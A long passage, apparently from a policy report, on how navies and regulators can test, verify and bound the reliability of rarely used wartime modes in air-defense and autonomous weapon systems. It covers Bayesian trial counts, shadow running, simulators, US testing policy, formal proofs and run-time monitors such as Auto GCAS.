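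Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give the latest version of the method. Suppose an assessor needs to show that a mode's failure rate is at most *b*. Before testing, the assessor has confidence *a* that the engineers met a much stricter target, *g*. The worst case consistent with this is that the rate is exactly *g* with probability *a*, and otherwise only just above *b*, where it is hardest to detect. After *n* clean trials, the odds that the mode is good enough are at least

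[*a* / (1 − *a*)] × [(1 − *g*) / (1 − *b*)]ⁿ

Each clean trial multiplies the odds by a number slightly above one. For a 0.1% limit and a target so strict that *g* is practically zero, the formula gives these requirements:

| Confidence before testing that the mode meets the strict target | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence in the 0.1% limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 2,940 |
| 80% | About 1,560 |
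| 90% | About 750 |
| 95% | None |

Good prior evidence can thus cut the testing by three-quarters. The danger, shown in the last row, is that an assessor who starts out confident enough needs no trials. If the navy can do only 30 runs, an assessor who begins 90% confident ends 90.3% confident. Almost all of that confidence comes from the prior, so a reviewer should spend most of their time checking where the 90% came from.

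Independent tests, a record of careful development and experience with comparable systems can all support a prior, according to Salako and Muhammad. The last is the hardest to supply for a secret mode. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*. For someone who began with no knowledge of the method, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A laboratory whose last five reserve modes all worked in war could claim an 86% chance that the next one will work, provided it is similar to the old ones. Few laboratories will have five modes with a combat record, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

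Prior evidence also has to be about the right conditions. Salako and Muhammad count only trials from one version of the software and one narrow set of conditions, such as a car crossing a junction with traffic lights on a dry day at 10 to 15 meters a second. They treat the next speed band as a separate case. By that standard, confidence that an air defense system works on patrol does not extend to how it works under jamming.

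Their paper also shows why test records need detail. A monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. In one of their cases, an assessor who knows only that the monitor failed once can regain 95% confidence after enough clean trials. Another assessor with the same prior beliefs knows which kind of failure it was and can never regain that confidence, because those beliefs allow that a good monitor would almost never fail in that way. A log that records only "failed" can make a system look safer than a fuller log would. When an automatic jammer fails a test, the navy should record whether it ignored a missile or jammed a friendly unit.

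Some of the standard assumptions are easier to relax. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes doubt about whether the trials are independent in the bound itself. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) shows how an operator can begin with limited use and let early safe operation justify wider use. That approach suits a self-driving truck in a mine much better than a reserve mode, because even limited use of a reserve mode could begin only after the enemy was able to watch it.

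The case for complete priors is stronger when someone has to choose between two options, as the *Alder*'s captain did, because relying on a bound can lead them to choose the wrong one. An official deciding whether to permit automatic launching has more reason to use the conservative method, since overconfidence could get a friendly crew killed.

### Combinations of settings

This section has so far treated the mode as a single thing that works or fails, but wartime settings change together, and some faults appear only in certain combinations. Twenty on-off settings have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Testing them all at one a minute would take about two years without a break.

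Testing every pair of settings is far easier. Any two settings have four cases to cover (both off, both on, and each on without the other), and each test covers one case for every pair. Eight tests are enough for 20 settings. *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022), documentation for a mathematics program, describes the construction. Every setting is off in the first test and on in exactly four of the other seven, and no two settings have the same four.

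These eight tests cover every on-off combination of any two settings. The first test covers "both off." Each setting is on in four of the other seven tests, so any two settings must both be on in at least one, because four plus four is more than seven. Since their sets of four differ, each setting is also on at least once while the other is off. There are 35 ways to choose four tests from seven, so eight tests could handle 35 settings. Seven tests can handle only 15. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) credits Katona, and Kleitman and Spencer, with establishing the smallest possible number of tests for on-off settings.

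The *Alder*'s six settings have 64 combinations, and six tests cover every pair:

| Test | Search radar | Jammer | Threat library | Identification rule | Missile launch | Shared tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patrol | Patrol | Patrol | Patrol | Patrol | Patrol |
| 2 | War | War | Patrol | War | Patrol | Patrol |
| 3 | War | Patrol | War | War | Patrol | War |
| 4 | War | Patrol | War | Patrol | War | War |
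| 5 | Patrol | War | Patrol | War | War | War |
| 6 | Patrol | War | War | Patrol | War | Patrol |

No row has all six settings at their wartime values, so the engineers should add that combination as a seventh test. Even then, they would never have run the reserve radar, automatic jamming and automatic launching together with the old threat library. The ship might operate that way for several minutes if the new library loads last.

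How much this matters depends on how many settings or conditions usually trigger a fault. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, collected evidence from several kinds of software. In 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyze, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In an early web browser and an early web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn worked, still reports the same pattern. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* advises covering combinations of four to six factors when strong assurance is needed, because testing pairs alone misses too much.

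These findings are encouraging, but the sample may make the method look more effective than it is. Another 233 medical recalls lacked enough information to analyze, and failures that occur only under a combination of five or six conditions are probably the hardest to diagnose. The closest case to an autonomous weapon was Remote Agent, software that planned a NASA spacecraft's operations without human help. Testing all pairs of inputs found over 80% of certain faults in its planning software but only about half of those in its engine and interfaces.

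Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for real-time software, where the order of events matters. Testers might include every condition behind the 2003 Patriot shootdown of an F/A-18 in their table of settings and still fail to reproduce the accident if they readied the launcher before the false missile track appeared.

The testers must also choose the right values. Kuhn and colleagues count the loss of Ariane 5 as a failure with a single trigger, a horizontal speed higher than Ariane 4's. No arrangement of tests would have found it unless the test values included Ariane 5's speed.

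Eight clean combination tests that cover every pair may also be a very good search for faults, but treated as repeated trials, they bound the failure rate at only about 31%, and even that bound requires the eight to be a fair sample of wartime use. They would probably miss a fault that appears in one of every 50 runs of a particular pair.

### Whether the trials resemble the war

All of these methods need a list of the situations the mode will face. Suppose engineers run a reserve mode 100,000 times without a failure, but 10% of wartime demands involve a kind of jamming that no trial included. The engineers have no evidence about those demands, so the mode could fail on every one. The upper bound on the wartime failure rate is therefore at least 10%, and a million more trials without that jamming wouldn't bring it below 10%. To claim a failure rate below 0.1%, the engineers would first have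 to show that untested situations will make up less than 0.1% of demands.

The enemy makes this harder because it chooses many of the demands. Reactor emergencies occur regardless of how well the protection system handles them, but an enemy that finds a weakness will exploit it as often as possible. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula can allow for this if the testers assume that any class of demand might make up the whole war. A 0.1% bound then requires about 3,000 failure-free trials of every class, or 150,000 trials for 50 classes. The bound holds however often the enemy causes each of those classes, but not if it creates a new one. Intelligence officers can estimate how likely that is, perhaps accurately, but engineers can't check the estimate by running more trials.

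## Rehearsing war settings without revealing or firing them

A reserve mode may need thousands of runs without a failure before anyone can call it reliable, and a navy can't do them in the open without revealing it. It also can't test an automatic launcher by leaving it live beside an air route. Engineers can still run most war settings in peacetime if they disconnect the weapons, keep the signals indoors or simulate part of the system, but each of these precautions removes something that would be present in a war.

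### The rules aboard an Aegis ship

The fullest public description of how a crew prepares for automatic firing concerns the US Navy's Aegis system. Scharre, in *Army of None* (2018), recounts a demonstration at the Navy's Aegis simulation center by Captain Galluch, a former commander of the destroyer *Ramage*. Aegis has four settings for engaging a track, meaning an object that the radar is following:

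- In manual, a person carries out each engagement.
- In Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of how to hit the track, and a person decides whether to fire.
- In Auto SM, the computer does more of the work, but a person still has to act before a missile launches.
- In Auto-Special, the computer fires at any track that meets preset rules unless someone stops it.

In the demonstration, a manual shot took less than a minute, Semi-Auto took less than half as long, and Auto-Special took a few heartbeats.

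A captain can apply different settings to different threats, such as Auto SM to aircraft and Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which leave less warning time. Months before a deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors drafts these rules from the expected missions and the intelligence on the region, and the captain approves them. The crew groups some of the rules into a package for a mass attack that one button activates, because a watch of ten or twelve people could otherwise miss incoming missiles while also handling helicopters, fighters and small boats. Galluch said crews test beforehand how the grouped rules overlap. Only the captain, or an officer the captain has authorized in writing, can activate them.

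Most of the time no rules are active, and Galluch described sailing for months that way. Scharre credits Aegis crews with nearly thirty years without an accident like the *Vincennes* shootdown of 1988, a record that the *Gettysburg* has since ended. Even before that, the record was weak evidence about Auto-Special, because the ships had it switched off for most of those years.

### Running the rules with the weapons disabled

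Crews can rehearse at sea because a device called the Fire Inhibit Switch prevents voltage from reaching the missiles, whatever command the software sends, unless someone inserts a key and turns it. When a ship arrives in its patrol area, the crew first runs the rules with firing disabled to see whether anything in the local traffic would make the ship shoot. This is shadow running, in which software makes decisions on live data but is blocked from acting on them.

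Shadow running is a good way to test whether the rules would select a harmless target. Suppose the *Alder* runs its wartime launch rules this way for a week, 5,000 friendly and civilian tracks pass by, and the rules select none of them. By the rule of three, the chance of a mistaken shot is at most about 0.06% per track, if the tracks are independent. They probably aren't quite independent, because the same airliners fly the same routes every day. To demonstrate the error rate that Patriot would have needed in 2003, the ship would have to continue the shadow run for more than five years.

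The week contains no enemy missiles, so it provides no evidence that the rules would stop any. It also can't show what happens after the first launch, because with the firing key off, the software picks a target but nothing flies. In a real fight, the ship's own missiles show up on its radar, the radar has to support them while still searching, and falling wreckage from the first hit shows up too.

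During the test, the *Alder*'s allies also operate as they do in peacetime, with their jammers silent, their radars on patrol frequencies and their pilots flying announced routes. If the *Alder* keeps its own radar on patrol pulses to protect the reserve mode, it transmits nothing new for an eavesdropper to learn from, but the crew tests its wartime launch rules on peacetime radar data.

Despite these gaps, rules that a crew has tested calmly can be safer than the crew's judgment under pressure. The *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter. The airliner was on its normal route and transmitting its identification signal. The captain fired, killing all 290 people aboard. Scharre thinks Aegis would not have fired under well-written rules. The crew could have checked that with a shadow run in the days before, with the same airline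 traffic overhead.

The firing key protects people only if the crew handles it properly. Rogers and Zemore, in *Integration and Interoperability Fratricide Safety*, describe how crews on the carrier *Forrestal* bypassed a similar safeguard in 1967. They were supposed to connect a rocket's firing cable only after the aircraft had moved into position for takeoff, where a stray rocket would fly off the bow. To save time, they connected it while the aircraft was parked and relied on an arming pin to keep the circuit open. On 29 July the wind pulled out a pin, a power surge fired the rocket into other parked aircraft, and 134 sailors died. A crew that leaves the firing key inserted during a rehearsal so that it can go live faster is similarly relying on a single barrier.

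A shadow run also loses its value when the software changes. *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025) notes that the Navy has shown it can update combat software during a deployment. A crew that receives an update would need to repeat the run before trusting the rules again.

### Chambers, benches and linked ships

Other methods can supply some of what shadow running lacks, though each has gaps of its own.

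| Method | What is real | What is simulated or missing | What an opponent could pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded chamber | Transmitter, antenna, waveform | Distance, movement, weather | Almost nothing |
| Test bench | Processor, software | Antenna, everything outside | Nothing by radio |
| Linked land-based systems | Several ships' combat systems | Radar input, radio links, most crew decisions | Data, if someone breaks into the network |
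| Joint Simulation Environment | Pilots, aircraft software | Everything outside the cockpit | Data, if someone breaks in |
| Closed range | Nearly all of one side's equipment | The enemy, the scale of a war | Any signal that reaches a satellite or a distant receiver |
| Switch-over exercise | Orders, crews, data loads | Weapons, reserve transmissions | Message traffic, changes in routine |

A shielded radio chamber has metal walls that keep signals in and foam spikes that absorb them before they can bounce. Inside, engineers can transmit a reserve waveform at a copy of an enemy receiver or check whether a jammer blinds the radar on the same aircraft. If the walls weaken a signal's power by a factor of ten billion, a transmission that a spy ship could detect from 300 kilometers in the open would be detectable from only about three meters, because received power falls with the square of the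 distance.

The US Air Force has a chamber at Edwards Air Force Base in California that is about 80 meters long and can hold a bomber, but it is too short for some tests. A radar beam settles into its final shape only beyond a distance of about 2*D*²/*λ*, where *D* is the width of the antenna and *λ* is the wavelength. For a three-meter antenna and a three-centimeter wavelength, that distance is 600 meters. Engineers can calculate the beam's shape at that distance from measurements taken close up, but they can't test a missile flying through it indoors.

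On a test bench, the real processor and software receive simulated signals through a cable. The simulated emergencies for the Sizewell B reactor were bench tests. The main advantage is speed, since a bench can run 3,000 two-minute engagements, the number needed for a 0.1% bound, in 100 hours. But engineers have to vary the engagements, and the bound covers only the kinds of signal they thought to simulate. The cable also bypasses the antenna and often the first stage of the receiver, which a powerful jammer can overload.

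The US Navy has connected whole ship systems in a similar way. *The Navy Distributed Engineering Plant (DEP) Bottom Up Review* (Foster, Flory and colleagues, 2009) describes a network of laboratories across the country that contain real combat systems, including Aegis. A control center in Dahlgren, Virginia, feeds them all the same scripted air battle at the same time. The systems exchange tracks over simulated data links as if they were sailing together, and analysts look for differences in what they show in the air. Developers can also test unfinished software on the network, while it is still fairly easy to change.

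A test usually involved four or five systems. Five ships form only ten of the 45 pairs in a group of ten, but six well-chosen tests of five ships each can cover every pair. The network is therefore one of the few places where a navy could discover in private that one frigate's new library labels another frigate's reserve radar as hostile. The testers would need clearance for both secrets and, because the radar input is simulated, a realistic model of the reserve signal.

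Operators do very little during a test on the network. That isolates faults in the equipment, but it would miss an ambiguous order like the one that led a Patriot launcher to fire at a Navy F/A-18 in 2003. Foster and colleagues also found organizational problems. The committee that requested tests often told the testers what to do but not which requirement the test served, and one slide in the review includes the question "What are we really testing and why?" Some tests never ran, and others produced analysis that the committee couldn't use.

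Rogers and Zemore explain why the Navy needs joint tests even when every system has passed its own tests. Safety engineers first studied weapons one at a time, but found that this missed the risks of a ship's systems working together. They then found that ships sharing tracks create hazards that no single ship has. When Rogers and Zemore wrote, the Navy had not yet defined its methods for analyzing fratricide across a whole force.

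### The F-35 simulator and how to check it

The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment, at Patuxent River in Maryland, can simulate more modern air defenses than a test range could provide. Pilots in cockpits that run the F-35's own software fly together against simulated aircraft and missile batteries. The Pentagon required 64 simulated missions to finish the F-35's formal operational test, which began in December 2018. Pilots completed them in September 2023. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, when the manufacturer had already delivered hundreds of the jets.

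Sixty-four missions can reveal a lot about tactics, but even if every mission had gone perfectly, as a simple count of trials they would bound a failure rate at only about 4.6%. Crews can use reserve modes freely in such a simulator because nothing leaves the building by radio. But the simulator also puts models of many secret modes in one place, so a single spy or intruder could do more damage than years of listening offshore.

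Engineers validate a simulator by comparing it with real events. For example, they fly an aircraft against a radar on a range, give the simulator the same starting conditions and see whether the results agree. Suppose the radar first detects the aircraft at 100 kilometers on average over 16 flights, with a standard deviation of 5 kilometers. The average is uncertain by about 5/√16, or 1.25 kilometers. If the simulator gives 102 kilometers, the difference is 1.6 times that uncertainty and could easily be chance. If it gives 106, the difference is nearly five times the uncertainty, and the engineers need to find the mistake. An official then accredits the simulator for a particular use, such as measuring detection in light jamming.

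A simulator's agreement with flight tests in light jamming is little evidence that it is accurate in heavy jamming. If it predicts detection at 40 kilometers with ten jammers running, and nobody has flown that test, the prediction rests entirely on its equations. Two or three flights in heavier jamming would probably improve the simulator more than a hundred more in light jamming. It also helps if a separate team builds the simulator, because otherwise it may share a mistake with the equipment it is meant to check, as the Mark 14 torpedo's depth recorder did.

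An enemy's hidden modes can't go through this process, because there is no recording to compare them with. Analysts can narrow the possibilities, since a radar's antenna and transmitter limit the frequencies it can use, but they still have to guess what to enter in the simulator. If an enemy has twelve reserve modes and the analysts come close on three, the simulator gives useful results for only those three, and the analysts can't tell which three they are.

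Guesses may be more useful for testing how a system reacts to surprise in general. A separate team could invent modes that the designers have never seen and record how often the ship ignores them, misidentifies them or fires at the wrong thing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the Pentagon to hire people to attack its autonomous systems in this way, by fooling their sensors and poisoning their training data. If the *Alder* mishandled six of 20 invented modes, the true share for modes of that kind could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. The range is wide, and the enemy's engineers may be more cunning than the team, but the result would be enough to rule out giving the launcher full authority to act on unfamiliar signals.

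### Ranges, and exercises that only change the settings

On a closed range, where the military controls access and the airspace, crews can fire real missiles at moving targets over real distances and in real weather. THAAD, an American missile defense system, missed in its first six intercept attempts over White Sands in New Mexico. According to the Carnegie Endowment, testing began in 1995, the manufacturer blamed the failures on rushed development and quality control, and the first system did not enter service until 2008. A simulation models each part as designed, so it would probably not have revealed a quality control problem.

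Testers can keep secrets on a range, as TACIT BLUE showed, but range testing exposes more about a mode that transmits than the other methods do. Testers can wait until no satellite is overhead, or reduce the power. They could also send the reserve waveform on an ordinary frequency one day and an ordinary waveform on the reserve frequency the next, so that no recording contains the whole mode. They would then have to test the reserve waveform and reserve frequency together in a chamber.

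In some exercises, crews can rehearse only the change to war settings, without the fighting. They receive the order, load a practice library, change the identification rule and then put everything back. They remove the firing key and connect the transmitters to a dummy load, which turns the radio power into heat. At little expense, this can reveal a ship that was missed in the changeover, as Knight Capital's technician missed one server. If each of ten ships has a 2% chance of ending up with the wrong version, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them will. Crews can also measure how long the fleet spends with only some ships switched over.

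Restoring the system to its normal state is part of the rehearsal. A ship that kept its practice threat library afterward, as one of Knight's trading desks kept its test data, could enter a real crisis with invented threats in its memory.

Such an exercise need not reveal any secret signal, but an opponent can notice a surge of messages or a group of ships going quiet, and may wonder whether it is really an exercise. In November 1983, NATO staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack. A navy can reduce the risk of a false alarm by announcing the dates in advance or by switching only a few ships at a time, but switching a few doesn't test what happens when the whole fleet changes together.

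### What US policy requires

The main American rules on testing such weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, writes that the current version, from January 2023, added significantly to the rules on review and testing. Among other things, it calls for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability and testable requirements that put the department's ethical principles for AI into practice.

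The directive also requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. When developers change a weapon after its operational test, they must check that its safety features still work, and any new or revised operating state needs further testing. Read literally, this covers many war settings, since a reserve mode or a package of automatic launch rules is an operating state. But the directive gives no numerical thresholds. Each program sets its own, so a launcher can comply even if its thresholds are lax.

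Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts human-supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or mass attacks, and Auto-Special seems to qualify. Exempt systems must still be tested, but a setting meant for the most severe attacks in a war can avoid the highest level of review.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The directive previously had no fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The 90 days ran out in early September, but as of early December 2026 the department had apparently not published a new version. A Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel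 Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI, but it keeps the requirement to test. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions", where a war setting may have to work. It also calls for officials to write standard test methods within 120 days and to plan a test range for AI, if money is available.

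### Fewer testers, and tools that don't exist yet

American law requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports independently on the results. Hegseth cut the director's office roughly in half in May 2025. The Carnegie Endowment puts the cuts at nearly 74% of the staff and 80% of the budget. Its staff figure probably includes contractors. If the office had about 80 contractors on top of its 94 employees, a reduction to 46 people in all would be a 74% cut.

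Schmidt and Guertin, who had both run the office, warned that September that many of its most experienced testers were leaving. The office has since dropped more than a third of its programs, but each remaining employee still has about 3.4 programs, up from 2.7, and much less help from contractors. Nobody has shown that a weapon has failed because of the cuts, and the armed services still have their own testers. But any damage would be hard to detect in peacetime, especially in settings that nobody uses until a war.

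More testers wouldn't solve every problem with software that learns from data. In a 2025 report, *Artificial Intelligence and War*, Carol Kuntz of CSIS traced most errors in AI systems to flaws in the training data, the workings of the algorithm or the user's reading of its output. Kuntz argued that the department lacks the tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be in war, and doesn't appear to be developing them. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* adds that proper benchmarking studies, which compare models on a shared set of tasks, are rare in national security.

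This matters less for Aegis as Scharre described it. ARI, an AI policy group, notes that Aegis and Patriot run on fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace why a given input led to a shot. A trained network has no such rules, and it may perform worse without warning on inputs unlike its training data. Wu and colleagues could measure how much accuracy their radar recognizer lost in heavier interference because they controlled the interference. A navy would need to predict the loss for interference that an enemy hasn't produced yet, a much harder problem than the one Kuntz wants the department to solve first. The standard methods the White House ordered may help with the easier part.

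### The case for fielding faster

The Trump administration argues that delay is dangerous too. In its memorandum, the White House blames "undue bureaucracy" for slowing the use of AI while competitors deployed their own. Hegseth announced a four-star command for autonomous warfare in September 2026, partly to fix an acquisition system that isn't keeping up with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Two days later, a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

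This argument has some merit. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the Navy ordered an uncrewed helicopter, the MQ-8C Fire Scout, in 2012 and flew it a year later, but did not clear it for operations until 2019. It decided to retire the aircraft in 2024. Ukraine cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Its drones are cheap, and one soldier told Carnegie that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it."

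Ukraine's method depends on thousands of flights a day against the real enemy. Crews can't report how a reserve mode performs at the front until the enemy has heard it, and if an automatic launcher shoots down an airliner, the crew can't undo that by no longer using it. Early testing of the Switchblade, an American attack drone, left out the enemy's jamming. Carnegie says the drone reached American forces fairly quickly but was unprepared for the electronic warfare in Ukraine.

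Speed matters most for data that a fleet needs during a crisis, because a new library can't help against a missile that has already arrived. A fleet can test such data quickly if it builds the test equipment beforehand. Ten benches, each running two-minute engagements, could test a new library in 1,000 engagements in under three and a half hours. The *Alder* could then run the library in shadow for the last hour before switching to it.

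Skipping these steps may not save time, because crews can refuse to use what they don't trust. A defense official told Carnegie that a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update during the Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024 because of uncertainty about using it in combat. If the crew had already watched the update make its decisions on live traffic with the firing key removed, the captain would have had some evidence for deciding whether to install it.

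## Proofs and built-in limits for modes that cannot be fully tested

Shadow runs, benches and simulators show how a war setting behaves in the cases engineers thought to try. For other cases, engineers can still rule out a few behaviors, such as firing with the safety lock engaged. They can prove in advance that the behavior will never occur, or build a separate mechanism that prevents it while the setting runs.

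### Code that is installed but switched off

Civil aviation has rules for software that an aircraft carries but doesn't normally run, such as functions for optional equipment that only some airlines buy. DO-178C, a 2011 standard for airborne software, calls this *deactivated code*. It is included on purpose and will run in certain configurations. NASA's software engineering handbook distinguishes it from dead code, which the software doesn't need and which can't be traced to any requirement. A dormant radar mode or automatic launch function fits the description of deactivated code.

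*DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the revised standard, says developers must identify such code when they plan the project, design a mechanism that prevents it from switching on by accident, and develop the code itself in the same way as the rest. The older version of the standard was vague about the code itself. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), written for engineers at the US aviation regulator, notes that some developers had looked after only the mechanism that kept the code off. Knight Capital did not properly look after either its old trading function or the mechanism for keeping it off.

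The standard allows lighter checks only for code that will not run in any configuration. A wartime reserve mode wouldn't qualify, because its owner expects to run it one day. Developers who cite years of trouble-free service as evidence must also consider whether part of the code was off during those years. A navy that followed this rule couldn't cite the *Alder*'s patrol record as evidence that the ship's reserve mode is reliable.

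A navy does not have to apply DO-178C to a radar or launcher, and doing so would solve only part of the problem. All of the standard's tests, including those for abnormal conditions, come from written requirements. If nobody has imagined a kind of jamming, nobody will have written a requirement for it, and developers can comply fully without testing it.

### Proving one property of a launcher

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design has a stated property in every case the design allows. Suppose the *Alder*'s launch software follows this rule:

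launch = [approved OR (automatic AND track qualifies)] AND NOT locked

The navy wants to know that no combination of settings permits a launch while the lock is engaged. If "locked" is true, then "NOT locked" is false, and an AND with a false part is always false. This proof doesn't depend on anything inside the square brackets, so it would still hold if engineers added forty more settings there. The person checking it doesn't need clearance for the secret mode, because the proof covers anything the mode might output.

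Now suppose a programmer puts the lock in the wrong place:

launch = [approved AND NOT locked] OR [automatic AND track qualifies]

On patrol, with automatic firing off, the two rules behave identically, so years of patrols wouldn't reveal the mistake. Tests of every pair of settings could also miss it, because it appears only when three conditions hold at once. A verification tool would search for any case in which "locked" and "launch" are both true, and would immediately find one in which the lock is engaged, automatic firing is on, and there is a qualifying track.

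Real launchers also have delays. Suppose the software stores an accepted launch order for two seconds while the missile powers up, and checks the lock only when it accepts the order. If the captain engages the lock during those two seconds, the missile still fires. To rule this out, engineers have to prove that the software can never be locked with an order stored. They check the starting state, which is locked with no order, and then each possible step:

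- Accepting an order is possible only when the launcher is unlocked.
- Engaging the lock deletes any stored order.
- Releasing the lock leaves the launcher unlocked.
- Firing uses up the order.

None of these steps leads to the forbidden state, so no sequence of them can, however long. If the programmer had forgotten to delete the order, the tool would have returned the sequence that causes the accident: unlock, accept, lock.

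Parnas objected that nobody could write a trustworthy specification for a battle against unknown weapons. That objection is much weaker here, because the specification is one sentence about the owner's own launcher. But the proof does not show whether a launch is wise once the lock is off. It also covers only the software's logic, not the wiring, which is a reason to keep a physical barrier like the Aegis firing key as well.

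### Proofs about neural networks

A trained network has no readable rule to check, but tools can still prove some things about it. The best-known case is a set of 45 small experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, and scores five possible turn instructions. In 2017 researchers began checking ten properties of these networks. One was that the network never reports that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The tools proved some of the properties and found inputs for which the networks violated others.

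These networks have only 300 neurons each, yet *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The checks are difficult because most of the neurons pass on a positive input unchanged ("on") and turn a negative one into zero ("off"), so 300 neurons can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of "on" and "off".

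The leading tools avoid trying every case by calculating ranges. Suppose a tiny network adds the outputs of two neurons, one receiving *x* and the other −*x*, where *x* lies between −1 and 1. Each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. That bound is too loose to prove that the sum never exceeds 1, so the tool splits the problem into two cases. When *x* is positive, the neuron receiving −*x* outputs zero, so the sum is at most 1. The same reasoning applies to the other neuron when *x* is negative, which completes the proof. A large network can require an enormous number of splits.

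The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu check. Bigger networks are usually tested on easier problems or in a reduced form. Some of the problems for the competition's largest network, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters, involved changing a single pixel. Its vision transformers, a common modern design, had only two or three layers and were right about 60% of the time, and its object detector had a much smaller core than the original.

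Researchers trained image classifiers to make proofs easier, then gave the tool that won the competition up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks. It ran out of time on 5% of them. The simplest of these networks labeled 84% of small test pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, the tool proved that the label would stay correct if every pixel's brightness changed by up to two steps out of 255. For changes of up to eight steps, a network trained for that case labeled 57% of the pictures correctly, and the tool proved that the label would stay correct for 35%.

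For a radar recognizer, such a proof would show that slight noise can't change the label of a known signal. A reserve mode differs from known signals by more than slight noise, so the proof wouldn't replace open-set recognition. The ACAS Xu properties were more useful because the inputs had a physical meaning, so "straight ahead and approaching" was easy to write as a range of numbers. Nobody can write "this is an airliner" as a range of pixel values or pulse measurements. The best candidates for proof are therefore small networks that steer or allocate, rather than large ones that identify targets.

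The tools can be wrong. The competition includes problems with known answers to catch false proofs, and a team loses 15 times as many points for a wrong answer as it gains for a right one. Ladner and colleagues warn that many tools model arithmetic as exact, but real computers round numbers, so borderline results can change with the machine.

### How a run-time limit works

When a system is too complex to prove anything useful about, engineers can put a simpler mechanism between it and the outside world. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the usual arrangement, which has a complex controller, a monitor and a tested fallback:

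1. The controller, which may be a person, a program or a neural network, proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after that action.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead unchanged.
4. If it couldn't, the fallback takes over until the system meets a set condition for handing control back.

The monitor has to act before the system breaks the limit. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car approaching a wall. A car that brakes at 8 meters per second squared needs *v*²/16 meters to stop from a speed of *v* meters per second. At 20 meters per second it needs 25 meters, so if it is 24 meters from the wall, it can no longer stop in time. If the monitor checks only every half second, the car can travel another 10 meters between checks, so the monitor must brake whenever a check finds the car less than 35 meters from the wall.

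The monitor doesn't need to know why the controller chose an action, so proving that the monitor works gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the proof when the controller changes. This matters a lot for war settings. If the *Alder* loads a new threat library at 06:25, nobody has time to verify it, but a limit that doesn't use the library still holds. Hobbs and colleagues add that a limit should raise confidence in a system but doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the controller.

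### Automatic ground collision avoidance

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

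In this case the complex controller is the pilot. The monitor compares the path of a recovery maneuver with a digital terrain map and takes over if the path would hit the ground or enter a safety margin above it. The fallback on the F-16 is always the same maneuver, a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, so engineers could test it thoroughly.

Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system stays off during landing and refueling, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. To decide how late it should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers settled on having it act less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would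 probably make pilots switch the system off.

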